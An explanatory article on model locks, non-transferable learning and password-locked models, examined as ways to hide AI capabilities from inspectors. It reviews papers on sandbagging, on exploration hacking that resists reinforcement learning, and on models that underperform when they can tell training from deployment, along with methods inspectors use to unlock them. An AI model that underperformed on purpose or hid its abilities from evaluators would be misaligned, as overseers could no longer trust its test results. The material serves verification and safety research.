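# Model locks and non-transferable learning as ways to hide AI capabilities from inspectors

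## What is a locked model, and why does it matter for inspecting a rival's AI?

A locked model is an AI model that its developer has changed so that it is difficult or impossible to use some of its abilities, or to teach it new ones, without a secret key. The key may be a password in the prompt, a set of numbers to write back into the model, a rule for rearranging its parts, or a code tied to a particular chip. Researchers designed most of these locks for companies, which spend heavily on training and want stolen copies to be worthless. The same techniques could also be used to hide a model's abilities from arms control inspectors.

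Suppose several states agree that no AI system may exceed a certain level of skill at breaking into computer networks, and that each will hand over its models for examination, as some proposals for international verification envisage. One state (the owner) submits a model. The other side's experts (the inspector) give it a hundred intrusion tasks, and it completes six. This result doesn't show that the model is harmless, because the inspector has tested it under only one set of conditions. The model may be weak, or it may be strong but locked, with the owner keeping the key needed to use its full ability.

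### What a failed test proves

If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into that network, unless it had access to leaked answers. A success therefore sets a lower bound on what the model can do, but a failure does not set an upper bound. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this a commonplace of AI evaluation and credits Barnett and Thiergart (2024) with stating it directly.

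When a model scores below its true ability, the cause is usually weak elicitation rather than deliberate concealment. Elicitation is the work an evaluator puts into drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools or extra training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that on some tasks that require a model to act over many steps, better elicitation changed the results much more than a newer version of the model did.

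Concealment makes inspection harder. Mahran explains that a model able to tell two situations apart can always answer as though it could not, but a model that cannot tell them apart has no way to fake the difference. From this, Mahran proves, in an idealised setting, that an examiner who sees only behaviour cannot detect when a stronger model exactly imitates a weaker one.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define three useful terms in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. In their example of translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator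 but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from someone if a prompt exists that would bring it out but that person does not know it. The same skill in the same file can therefore be hidden from an inspector but known to its owner.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws much the same distinction between competence and performance. It borrows a test from philosophy, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This test is a little awkward to apply to locked models, because a locked model without its key may be unable to produce the right answer, however hard anyone tries to elicit it.

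Greenblatt and colleagues also restrict their definition to prompts, which leaves out keys that act on the model's internals. A broader definition is more useful for inspection, in which a hidden capability is one that the model has but does not show to anyone without the key, whatever form the key takes. If the key consists of missing pieces of the model, the incomplete file given to the inspector perhaps does not, strictly speaking, have the capability. But the owner has both the file and the missing pieces, and an agreement about what a state's AI can do ought to count both.

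### The Volkswagen comparison

Greenblatt and colleagues liken a laboratory that hides capabilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid the emissions of its diesel cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles, of model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected official emissions tests. During a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it cut them back, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not predict the cars' emissions on the road.

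Volkswagen installed the software in cars from model year 2009 onwards, and the EPA issued its first notice of violation in September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that federal and Californian regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. A week after the notice, the EPA announced that it would screen for such devices. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

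A locked model has an advantage over Volkswagen's software for its owner, because it is weak in every setting until someone supplies the key and so doesn't need to recognise a test. Volkswagen's software did, because the same car had to be clean for the examiner and powerful for the customer. Testing the car on the road would therefore have exposed Volkswagen, but testing a locked model under realistic conditions would only produce more weak results. The strong version runs when the owner applies the key, presumably on the owner's own computers.

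### What the inspector has to work with

A lot then depends on how much of the model the owner hands over. A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It lets a user adapt a model to a new task with a few examples, far more cheaply than training one from scratch (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *SOPHON*). Instead of changing all the weights, the user can train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. Distillation trains one model to copy the outputs of another, so someone who can only put questions to a model may still get an approximate copy.

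An inspector with black-box access can send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also provides the weights and code, so the inspector can fine-tune the model or look at what happens inside it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds a grey-box level between the two, which gives a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.

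### Passive and active protection

Research on model locks grew out of efforts to protect intellectual property, because models are expensive to train but easy to copy. *CHIP* (2025), which proposes a way to protect models, divides such protections into passive and active ones.

Passive protection helps an owner prove, after a theft, that the model was theirs. A watermark is information the owner plants in the model for this purpose, either in the weights or as an unusual response to a chosen input. A fingerprint is a characteristic the model already has, which the owner measures and looks for in the suspect copy. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "model fingerprinting" more broadly, for any method of verifying a model's identity or provenance. Neither watermarks nor fingerprints stop a stolen copy from working. Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) object to passive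 methods in *LymphNode* because a thief can keep running the model and making money from it, whatever the owner can prove. A watermark also poses little problem for an inspector, because the model still shows what it can do.

Active protection prevents unauthorised people from using all or part of a model. Only active protection can hide a capability, because only it reduces what someone without the key can get out of the model. There is also less research on it, at least for image and video generators. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds a shortage of such defences for those models.

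The same training method can be used to prove ownership of a model or to control who uses it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, trained image classifiers to react to a faint pattern of pixels laid over a picture. To prove ownership, they made a classifier that read plain handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy and patterned ones with 10.2%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The owner can point to this drop in accuracy in a stolen copy as evidence of ownership. To control use, they reversed the effect so that the pattern acted as a key, and the classifier scored 98.5% with it and 11.6% without it.

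### What the key restores

For an inspector, it makes more sense to sort active methods by what the owner gains from applying the key than by how they work, which varies widely. The owner may get a working model, a stronger model, performance on excluded data, or the ability to retrain the model.

Some locks leave a model broken for anyone without the key. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes AdaLoc, in which the owner sets a small group of influential weights to zero. The key is a list of their positions and the values to write back. Without it, a classifier for 100 kinds of image scored 1.02%, about the level of guessing. LymphNode adds a fixed disturbance to the model's internal signals and cancels it only when the input carries a hidden credential. Encrypting the weights also makes a model unusable without the key. Submitting a broken model for inspection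 would be odd, though, because the inspector would wonder why anyone had paid to train it.

Some locked models work acceptably without the key and better with it, which is closer to what the inspector should worry about. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) present what they call Tiered Language Models. The released weights work as an ordinary language model. Rearranging roughly 5% of them according to the key produces a model with knowledge that the ordinary one lacks. In one test, the keyed version recalled all of 400 invented biographies and the public version recalled none. The largest model in these experiments had 650 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. For a model with 100 billion weights, they calculate that the key would take up about 266 kibibytes, small enough to email. An adapter in the size class that matched their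 method on a small model would take up 1.9 gibibytes. Password-locked models, which perform well only when a secret string appears in the prompt, also belong in this group.

*Performance on excluded data.* Non-transferable learning trains a model to be accurate on one body of data, the source domain, and to fail on another, the target domain. Often the model has no key in the ordinary sense. When it does have one, as with the pixel pattern, the key marks an input as permitted. Wang and colleagues showed the effect only for image classification, but a state that managed something similar with a language model could submit one that looked normal on most subjects and incompetent in the one the agreement restricts.

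A lock can restrict how well a model can be retrained. A non-fine-tunable model works as released, but fine-tuning improves it little or takes a lot of resources to do so. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train only a secret selection of the weights (70% in their main experiments), leave the rest at their random starting values, and release them all without disclosing which are which. Anyone who then fine-tunes the whole model disturbs weights that were never part of the learned solution. In one test, models judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. An ordinary small model and a protected one both started at about 51%, roughly chance for a yes-or-no task. Fine-tuning raised the ordinary model to 79.4% and the protected one to 63.8%. The key to the lock is the record of which weights were trained, and using it restores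 only part of the lost improvement.

SOPHON has the same aim but uses no key. Its owner would instead keep a copy of the original, untreated model. Locks against retraining matter even when they don't hide a capability themselves, because they obstruct fine-tuning, which Greenblatt and colleagues found to be an effective way to bring out capabilities hidden by other means.

### The inspector in the thief's place

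Nearly all of this work assumes that the model's owner is honest and the adversary is a thief. The thief in the AdaLoc paper has every weight of the locked model, knows its architecture, and has some computing power and a limited stock of suitable data. He may fine-tune, distil or prune the model or add adapters, but he doesn't have the key. If the owner is instead a state hiding what its AI can do, an inspector with white-box access is in roughly the same position as the thief. Evidence that a lock keeps thieves out is therefore also evidence that it could keep inspectors out, and inspectors can use attacks that defeat it.

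The original papers mostly don't discuss this. Wang and colleagues warn briefly, in the ethics statement of their non-transferable learning paper, that a malicious trainer could use the method to plant hidden triggers in a model and release it. Greenblatt and colleagues are the main exception, because they locked models to represent the problem of an auditor facing hidden capabilities.

An inspector's position differs from a thief's in two ways. The thief knows that the model is worth stealing and what he wants it for, while the inspector may not know whether the model has a lock or which skill it hides. The thief also wants to save money. Deng and colleagues note that a thief can train a model from scratch if fine-tuning the stolen one costs more, so a lock works against theft if it makes stealing the model uneconomic. An inspector has no use for the model itself and could reasonably spend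 more than it is worth to learn what it can do.

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy knows its whole design and lacks only the key. Model locks vary in how well they meet this standard. Pei and colleagues let their attacker know the general mechanism but not see the model's internal signals, so their results are little evidence of how the lock would fare against an inspector with white-box access. Yan (2026) reports in *SpanKey* that a lock which feeds a secret key into the model's middle layers fails if the weights leak along with a small amount of labelled data. AdaLoc and the Tiered Language Models assume from the start that the attacker has the weights, though El Feghali and colleagues say they offer no cryptographic proof of security.

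Even a lock that fully met Kerckhoffs's standard might not be enough for a state that wants to hide its model's capabilities. A cipher can protect a message even when the enemy knows the message is encrypted, but a state that submits a locked model as a weak one needs the inspector to believe that there is no lock.

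## How do key-dependent weights make a model fail for anyone without the key?

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, so it gives wrong answers if its weights are in the wrong places. For example, an artificial neuron with weights 2 and −1 multiplies each input by the matching weight and adds the results, so the input (3, 1) gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the owner stores the weights in the opposite order, (−1, 2), and keeps the instruction to swap them back as the key, anyone without the key gets −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1 from the same input.

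The owner could also lock the same neuron by replacing the 2 with a zero, which leaves (0, −1) and again gives −1. The key would then be an instruction to put the 2 back in the first position. Alternatively, the owner could leave the stored weights in the wrong order permanently and swap the inputs as they arrive. The neuron then multiplies (1, 3) by (−1, 2) and gets 5 again. The correct weights never have to go back into the file, so this method suits a lock that works inside a chip.

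Someone without the key can attack the lock in two ways. If they know that the right answer for (3, 1) is 5, they can try both orders of the weights and keep the one that works. They can also ignore the key and work out new weights from examples. If (3, 1) should give 5 and (1, 1) should give 1, the weights must be 2 and −1. Most attacks on real locks are larger versions of these two, either searching for the key or retraining the model until it works without one.

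### Changing the stored weights

*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020), an early design, encrypts every weight using parts of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. It derives a separate key for each weight from one master key. It then writes the weight in binary, flips each bit where the weight's key has a 1, and looks up the result in a fixed substitution table. The table's output, read as an ordinary number, replaces the weight. A user with the master key reverses these steps for every query, so no decrypted copy of the model stays in memory for a thief to take.

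Alam and colleagues tested this on three small image classifiers, for handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. The largest had about 1.25 million weights. The right key restored the original accuracy, while 100 randomly chosen wrong keys reduced it to the level of random guessing. They don't give the length of their key, but AES keys are at most 256 bits long, so the secret is tiny. Decryption slows the model down, though. It added noticeably more delay to the largest classifier than to the other two, and a modern language model has many thousands of times more weights to decrypt.

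A lock can make a model fail by changing only the small share of weights that most affect its output. AdaLoc, by Wang and colleagues, ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights, then sets the weights of the top 5% to zero. Restoring those weights raised the score of ResNet-152, an image classifier, from 1.02% to 88.88% on the 100-category test. BERT, a small language model, sorted news stories into four topics with 25.3% accuracy when locked and 87.2% when unlocked. Both locked scores are about what random guessing would produce.

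Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the collapse. Suppose the owner removes the largest weights in each layer, a fraction α of the total number. Those weights must account for at least a fraction α of the layer's total squared weight, so at most 1 − α of it remains. Over L layers, the main term in their limit on how much the model's outputs can vary is multiplied by (1 − α)^L. With α at 5% and 50 layers, that is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A network whose outputs hardly vary gives nearly the same answer to every question. The proof assumes that the weights are independent random numbers that average zero, which isn't true of trained weights, so it helps explain the collapse but doesn't guarantee it.

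For a model with 100 billion weights, an AdaLoc key containing 5% of the weights would be five billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is more than 30,000 times the size of the rearrangement key that El Feghali and colleagues calculated for such a model. Wang and colleagues have not tested AdaLoc on models that generate text. They suggest that ability may be spread across more of the weights in such models, which could make a small set of decisive weights harder to find.

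### Holding the key in a chip

The owner can also build the key into the hardware that runs the model. In 2020, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed the hardware-protected neural network (HPNN), in which each bit of the key determines whether the chip reverses the sign of one neuron's value. The owner trains the model with those reversals in place, so on any other chip the signs come out wrong.

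HPNN suits small image classifiers better than large language models, which have so much redundancy that a few wrong signs hardly matter. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLA* that HPNN only slightly reduced the performance of language models in most of their settings. Large language models tend to contain a few internal values, called outliers, that are far bigger than the rest, and disturbing them does a lot of damage. Their own lock, LLA, finds the neurons in one layer that produce the outliers and shuffles those neurons' values in groups of 16.

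Shuffling alone would leave a weakness. An attacker could switch neurons off one at a time to find the handful that matter, and then try every order of just those. LLA therefore blends the chosen values before shuffling them, so that each carries a similar share of the information. If h stands for the layer's values, R for the blending, K for the shuffle and W for the weights that come next, the full calculation is

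h · R · K · (Kᵀ Rᵀ W) = h · W

where Kᵀ and Rᵀ are the operations that undo K and R. The owner works out the part in brackets in advance and stores it as a single block of weights. The chip performs K as the numbers pass through. With the right key everything cancels and the original model comes back, just as the swapped inputs met the swapped weights in the two-weight example. Without it, the values reach the wrong weights.

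Li and colleagues applied LLA to four language models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The models originally scored between 54.6% and 65.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Wrong keys made all four unusable in every configuration. The key uses 3.5 bits per protected neuron, so protecting 8,192 neurons takes 28,672 bits, or about 3.5 kilobytes. With a 7,168-bit key, the lock added less than 0.1% to the computation.

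The chip can store the key in tamper-resistant memory or derive it from small physical variations left by manufacturing. The same model file would then work on the owner's machines and fail on an inspector's, and no operator would need to know the key. This would require someone to make the chips. Li and colleagues describe the circuit but ran their experiments on an ordinary workstation.

### Training a model to need its key

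Deep-Lock, AdaLoc and LLA all lock a finished model. *ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the model to need a key. It uses an AI image editor to repaint 95% of the training pictures according to a short instruction, such as "with oil pastel", and keeps their correct labels. It leaves the other 5% unedited but labels them with an invented category. A model trained on this mixture recognises repainted pictures and assigns unedited ones to the invented category.

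To use the model, the owner repaints each new picture in the same way, so the key consists of the instruction, the particular image editor and its settings. Across five image datasets and several types of classifier, the locked models averaged 92.28% accuracy on repainted pictures and 5.72% on unedited ones. Shi and colleagues list ModelLock among the few active protections for image generators, but in these experiments the locked models classify pictures or pick out objects in them, and the generator only applies the key.

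SpanKey, Yan's design, puts the key into the model's internal signals. The owner keeps a small set of secret vectors (lists of numbers), b₁ to bₘ, and for each query mixes them in random proportions to make a key k. At chosen layers, the key then rescales each signal h:

h′ = h × (1 + γ tanh k)

The function tanh keeps the key's effect between −1 and 1, and γ sets how strong it is. Any mixture of the secret vectors works as a key, so the owner can use a different key every time. The language-model tests used 16 vectors. For GPT-2, whose signals are 768 numbers wide, that means 12,288 secret numbers for each layer that receives the key.

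Training the model only with the right keys didn't work. On a ten-category picture test, Yan's classifier scored 90.4% with the right key and 90.1% with a wrong one because it had learned to ignore the key, which Yan calls key absorption. The most successful remedy was to give the model an extra "reject" answer and train it to choose that answer whenever the key was wrong. Accuracy was then 90.3% with the right key and zero without it. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, classified film reviews as positive or negative with 94.5% accuracy when it had the right key, and otherwise rejected every review.

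Free-form text has no reject category, so for text generation Yan trained GPT-2 to be as uncertain as possible without the key. The model's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty roughly equal to the number of words it is choosing among at each step, was 14.77 with the key and 42,263 without it. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so the locked model was close to picking words at random.

### Searching for the key

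Most of these locks have too many possible keys for an attacker to try them all. In LLA, a single group of 16 neurons can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, and a model with 8,192 protected neurons has 512 such groups. Attackers therefore check whether a nearly correct key makes the model slightly better. If it does, they can start from a guess and improve it step by step.

Li and colleagues built their strongest attack on this idea. They treated the unknown key as a set of adjustable numbers and trained them to bring the locked model's outputs closer to those of an unlocked copy. The attack worked against HPNN-style sign reversals, and for one of the four language models it recovered the entire key under several settings. Against LLA's shuffles, it put at most 86% of 256 neurons back in place, and at most 38% of 8,192.

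These results are encouraging for a model's owner, but the attacks used little computing power. Each attempt had two hours on a workstation, and Li and colleagues reported the best of three. They write that model locking offers "guaranteed security", but they show only that these attacks failed, which is weaker than a proof. A government could use thousands of times more computing power on the same problem.

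The attacker in Li and colleagues' scenario can query a working copy of the model, through a cloud service or a licensed chip, and compare its answers with those of the locked model. A state that wanted to hide a capability would be unlikely to give an inspector such a copy, so the inspector would have to rely on text or tasks with known answers. Li and colleagues found that attacks of this kind worked less well.

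ModelLock's key is an editing instruction of a few ordinary words, so it is easier to guess. Gao and colleagues gave attackers the same image editor and let them try random instructions on a classifier of pet breeds. When the key was a painting style, the classifier averaged 62.82% accuracy with these guesses, compared with roughly 92% with the correct instruction. When the owner had modified the editor, the average fell to 6.46%. Attackers who also had ten repainted pictures and asked GPT-4V to guess the instruction reached 68.48% with the plain editor and 37.19% with the modified one. Most of the protection therefore comes from modifying the editor. Gao and colleagues recommend doing this with add-ons from public collections, but an inspector with enough time could presumably try them all.

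### Retraining without the key

Retraining has been the more successful attack. Yan gave an attacker the weights of a SpanKey digit classifier and 50 labelled pictures, about five for each digit, but not the secret vectors. The attacker removed the reject answer and fine-tuned the rest of the model. Accuracy rose to 97.9%, while a new network trained on the same 50 pictures reached only 64.8%. Fine-tuning only the last layer worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model. The weights still held nearly all of the classifier's skill, and the lock had mainly trained the final layer to choose the reject answer.

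ModelLock may have the same weakness, since it also trains the model to put unauthorised inputs into an extra category. Gao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning without the private training data wouldn't easily restore the model, but in their robustness tests the attacker tries to guess the key instead of fine-tuning the model.

Older weight locks have also performed poorly. Alam and colleagues report that an attacker with 10% of the training data could restore HPNN classifiers to 82.43% accuracy on clothing images and 78.53% on everyday objects. Wang and colleagues tested AdvParams, NNSplitter and CoreLocker, which alter or disable a limited set of influential weights or channels. They locked each model on a handwritten-digit task, then fine-tuned it to classify other images. On the 100-category test, models locked with these methods scored between 76% and 87% without the key, compared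 with 87% for the authorised version. The comparison somewhat favours AdaLoc, because Wang and colleagues restricted AdaLoc's updates to the weights that the owner withholds.

Direct attacks on AdaLoc used fine-tuning on up to 20% of the relevant data. The best recovery was 28.3% on clothing, 26.6% on everyday objects and 6.1% on the 100-category test. Deep-Lock resisted attack better, and its accuracy never rose above chance when the attacker had 10% of the training data.

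But these last two results are probably less impressive than they look. Ten per cent of the digit collection is 6,000 pictures, and Yan trained a small digit classifier from scratch to 96.9% accuracy with 5,000. An attacker who threw the encrypted weights away and started again would have done far better than one who tried to repair them. The same is likely true of AdaLoc on clothing, where 20% of the data is 12,000 pictures. The low scores show that a locked file can be a terrible starting point for fine-tuning, but a more skilful attacker might still be able to extract something from it. Wang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and they rely on an earlier analysis of CoreLocker for distillation, pruning and adapters.

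LLA has a different weakness. It puts the whole lock in one layer of one block, and Li and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough computing power might use distillation to replace that block. They say that fine-tuning with a wrong key can take more computation than training from scratch, which may deter a thief but not necessarily an inspector.

Much of this evidence comes from people promoting their own locks, who have reason to attack older schemes harder than their own. Yan is an exception, and published the SpanKey design together with a highly effective attack on it that needs few resources.

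### Broken models and plausibly weak ones

Most of these locks leave the model obviously broken without the key, so they would be little use for deceiving an inspector even if they resisted every attack. An inspector given a classifier that guesses at random, or a language model that produces nearly random words, would reject it or ask for the key.

Many of the locks are also easy to see in the files. Anyone can tell which weights AdaLoc has removed because they are set to zero, so Wang and colleagues don't try to hide their positions. SpanKey's most effective version has an output used only to reject people without the key, and ModelLock's classifiers have a category that corresponds to nothing real. Gao and colleagues locked a model that outlines objects in street scenes, and without the key it drew the meaningless rectangle they had trained it to draw.

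In a few experiments, the model without the key could pass for an ordinary, weak model. The chest X-ray figures are AUROC scores, which give the chance that the model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Lock and task | With the key | Without the key | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: chest X-rays | 0.827 | 0.702 | 0.5 |
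| Gao and colleagues: pet breeds, with an added object as the key | 93.7% | 48.5% | 2.7% |
| Yan: ten kinds of picture, uncertainty training | 79.2% | 47.8% | 10% |
| Yan: ten kinds of picture, "cplus" variant | 86.5% | 44.1% | 10% |

An inspector who saw the X-ray model score 0.702 might well take it for a mediocre diagnostic tool, though none of these researchers was aiming for that. Yan treats the leftover accuracy as a shortcoming and prefers the version that rejects everything, which is sensible if the goal is to make a stolen copy worthless. Gao and colleagues do suggest, as future work, locks that give different levels of performance to holders of different keys.

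Whether a weak score is believable also depends on what the inspector expects. Yan's picture classifier normally scores close to 90%, so a score of 44% from the same design would make an inspector suspicious. A huge language model that performed like a small one would presumably do the same. The losses in the table also affect everything the model was trained to do, whereas a state evading a limit on cyber skills would want a model that did well on most tasks and poorly only on cyber ones.

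None of the four examples is a language model. LLA and SpanKey wrecked the language models they locked, and HPNN barely affected them. Tiered Language Models and password-locked models come closer to what a deceptive state would need, because they can still write normally without the key.

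## How well does a password in the prompt hide a capability?

A developer can train a strong language model to answer like a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues found that they could often restore most of the hidden skill without the password by fine-tuning the model on a single good answer. Other researchers have since had similar success with larger models. But in 2026, one group reported that fine-tuning barely worked on a stronger version of this password lock.

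### How to build the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues start with a strong model and a weak one, and have both answer the same problems. They call each model's way of answering a policy. If x is a problem and p is the password, the training set D is

D = {(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(p + x + p, strong answer to x)}

where ∪ means that the set contains both kinds of example. Suppose x asks for a program that sorts a list. One example contains only the request, followed by the weak model's faulty program. Another has the password before and after the request, followed by a program that works. The strong model trains on thousands of such examples and learns to write good programs only when it sees the password.

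The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as a remark about swordfish or a string of chess moves, so that the model wouldn't treat any extra text as the password. The researchers also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task. The locked model therefore learned to give poor answers that looked like real attempts.

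They used four realistic tasks:

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion weights | Pythia, 1 billion |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder, 7 billion | Pythia, 1 billion |
| MMLU multiple-choice exam | 15,439 | Mistral, 7 billion | Pythia, 7 billion |

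A fifth task was to apply a sequence of simple functions to some digits. It used tiny models of 18 million weights that the researchers could train from scratch. For the four main tasks, they used separate sets of problems to lock, unlock and test the model, so it couldn't score well on the test by memorising answers.

### Unlocking the model with a few good answers

To unlock the models, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned them on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good answers. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for code and mathematics. On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the lost performance if the model trained on it many times. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer is a single letter, which gives the model much less information than a whole program does.

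This small number also helps an inspector interpret the result. If a model gets better at programming after training on one example, it must have had the skill already, because it can't have learned to program from a single example. If it improves only after training on a million programs, it may have learned the skill during the inspection.

Using a different password for each subject didn't help much. Greenblatt and colleagues locked some models this way and then fine-tuned them on 512 demonstrations from one subject. Performance on the other subjects usually rose about as much as it did after training on all of them, although MMLU results varied by subject. Demonstrations also carried over between code and mathematics in a model locked on both. Using several passwords also made the locks worse, as the models did better without the password and worse with it.

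An inspector might therefore be able to uncover a dangerous skill with demonstrations of a harmless one, though in these experiments the harmless subjects were locked too. If a state locked only its model's skill at breaking into networks, demonstrations of ordinary programming might do little to reveal it, because the model would already be solving ordinary programming problems well.

### Unlocking the model by grading its answers

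If inspectors have no good demonstrations but can tell whether an answer is right, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its better answers. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model produce 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining errors.

Reinforcement learning worked much less well at recovering the hidden capability in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a one-billion-weight model that hardly ever solved a problem. Reinforcement learning can't reward good answers if the model never gives any. It generally failed altogether when Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to produce random text without the password.

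A state that wants its model to look believably weak must decide whether to let it succeed sometimes. If the model completes 6% of intrusion tasks, 640 attempts should yield about 38 successes for an inspector to reward. If it completes none, the inspector has no successes to reward, but the model may look suspiciously bad. On very hard tasks, however, a score of zero might be believable.

### Why unlocking is so cheap

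The locked model still has the knowledge it needs to give strong answers. Locking teaches it a rule about when to give them, and changing that rule takes much less training than teaching a model to program. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that they had trained the model specifically to give strong answers when the prompt contained the password. Those answers were therefore probably easier to bring out than a naturally hidden skill would be.

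A lock that is present from the beginning of training is somewhat harder to undo. In the toy task, unlocking models that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked from scratch took two to four times as much data as unlocking models they had locked afterwards, though it still took few demonstrations.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, looked at how the rule works inside the model. ("Sandbagging" is deliberate underperformance on a test.) At each layer, they averaged the model's internal signals, h, when it was answering properly and when it was withholding, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, v. They then set the signal's position along that direction to its value in the unlocked model, t:

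h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this position was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As they moved it from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then rose sharply. A direction they worked out from school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology. The direction therefore seems to control whether the model withholds answers, whatever the subject, which may be why Greenblatt and colleagues could unlock several passwords at once.

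The method needs only two to five pairs of signals to find the direction, but for these locks Le and colleagues used the password to get the unlocked signals, and an inspector wouldn't have it. Without using the password at all, they recovered only about 28% of the lost performance on dangerous subjects. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) suggests writing the beginning of the answer instead and letting the model continue. This brings back part of the hidden skill, and an inspector could use the resulting signals in place of the unlocked ones.

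### When the inspector's own answers are poor

The quality of the demonstrations matters. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models became better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below what they could do with the password. Adding more of these answers didn't fix the problem. They say this weakens the conclusions of tests like the one Anthropic ran on its Claude 3 model, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude to look for skills related to weapons and hacking. Even good demonstrations only partly recovered the ability to explain errors in code, perhaps because the model couldn't imitate them closely.

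This could be a serious problem for an inspector from a state with weaker AI, who might have no one able to demonstrate the skill. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, by Ryd and colleagues (2026), offers a partial solution. The model is first fine-tuned on weak demonstrations, which break its pattern of underperforming, and reinforcement learning can then bring out its best work. Neither step was reliable alone. Without the demonstrations, reinforcement learning almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the grading.

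Ryd and colleagues tested this on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb...* reports that the underperforming model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which gave plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time when instructed to. The supervisors were much weaker models, including the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights.

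MATS, a research programme involved in the study, notes that the method depends on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use. A model that can tell them apart may do well in training and then underperform again afterwards. This is a bigger problem for a company that wants to use the model than for an inspector, who learns what the model can do once it does well in training.

A model may also sabotage the reinforcement learning itself. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform in particular ways. These models resisted reinforcement learning meant to draw out their biosecurity and AI research skills, while still performing well on related tasks.

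### Passwords that control access

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed using a password in the prompt to restrict access to a model's knowledge. They trained models to refuse medical questions unless the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's question) contained a key of ten random tokens (short pieces of text). For each medical question, they showed the model a helpful answer and a refusal, and trained it to prefer the answer when the key was present and the refusal when it was not.

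The experiments used two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. With the key, the locked Llama 3 model scored 92.5 on medical questions, compared with 91.8 for a copy with ordinary medical training and no lock. The locked model scored 63.9% on MMLU with or without the key, slightly below the original model's 65.2%. A password can therefore shut off one subject with little effect on the model's other abilities.

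Liu and colleagues describe the lock as robust because their models refused in every test with a wrong key. They tried ten random keys at each of three lengths, which shows that a casual guess won't work. They didn't test near misses, such as the right key with one token changed, or try fine-tuning. El Feghali and colleagues argue that all locks that put the credential in the prompt are vulnerable to fine-tuning, because an attacker can train the model to behave as though the credential were there.

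SudoLM also differs from a password-locked model in that an inspector would see it refuse, which doesn't suggest that it lacks the knowledge. Inspectors might still not find the refusal suspicious, because companies routinely train models to refuse dangerous requests. They would have to insist on testing a version that answers.

### Larger models and stronger locks

Greenblatt and colleagues say they did not model a developer who deliberately hides capabilities from auditors. Such a developer might also train the model to resist fine-tuning, and the experiments can't show whether fine-tuning would work against that. They made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts. They also measured only what a password could bring out, not what the model might gain from tools or much longer training.

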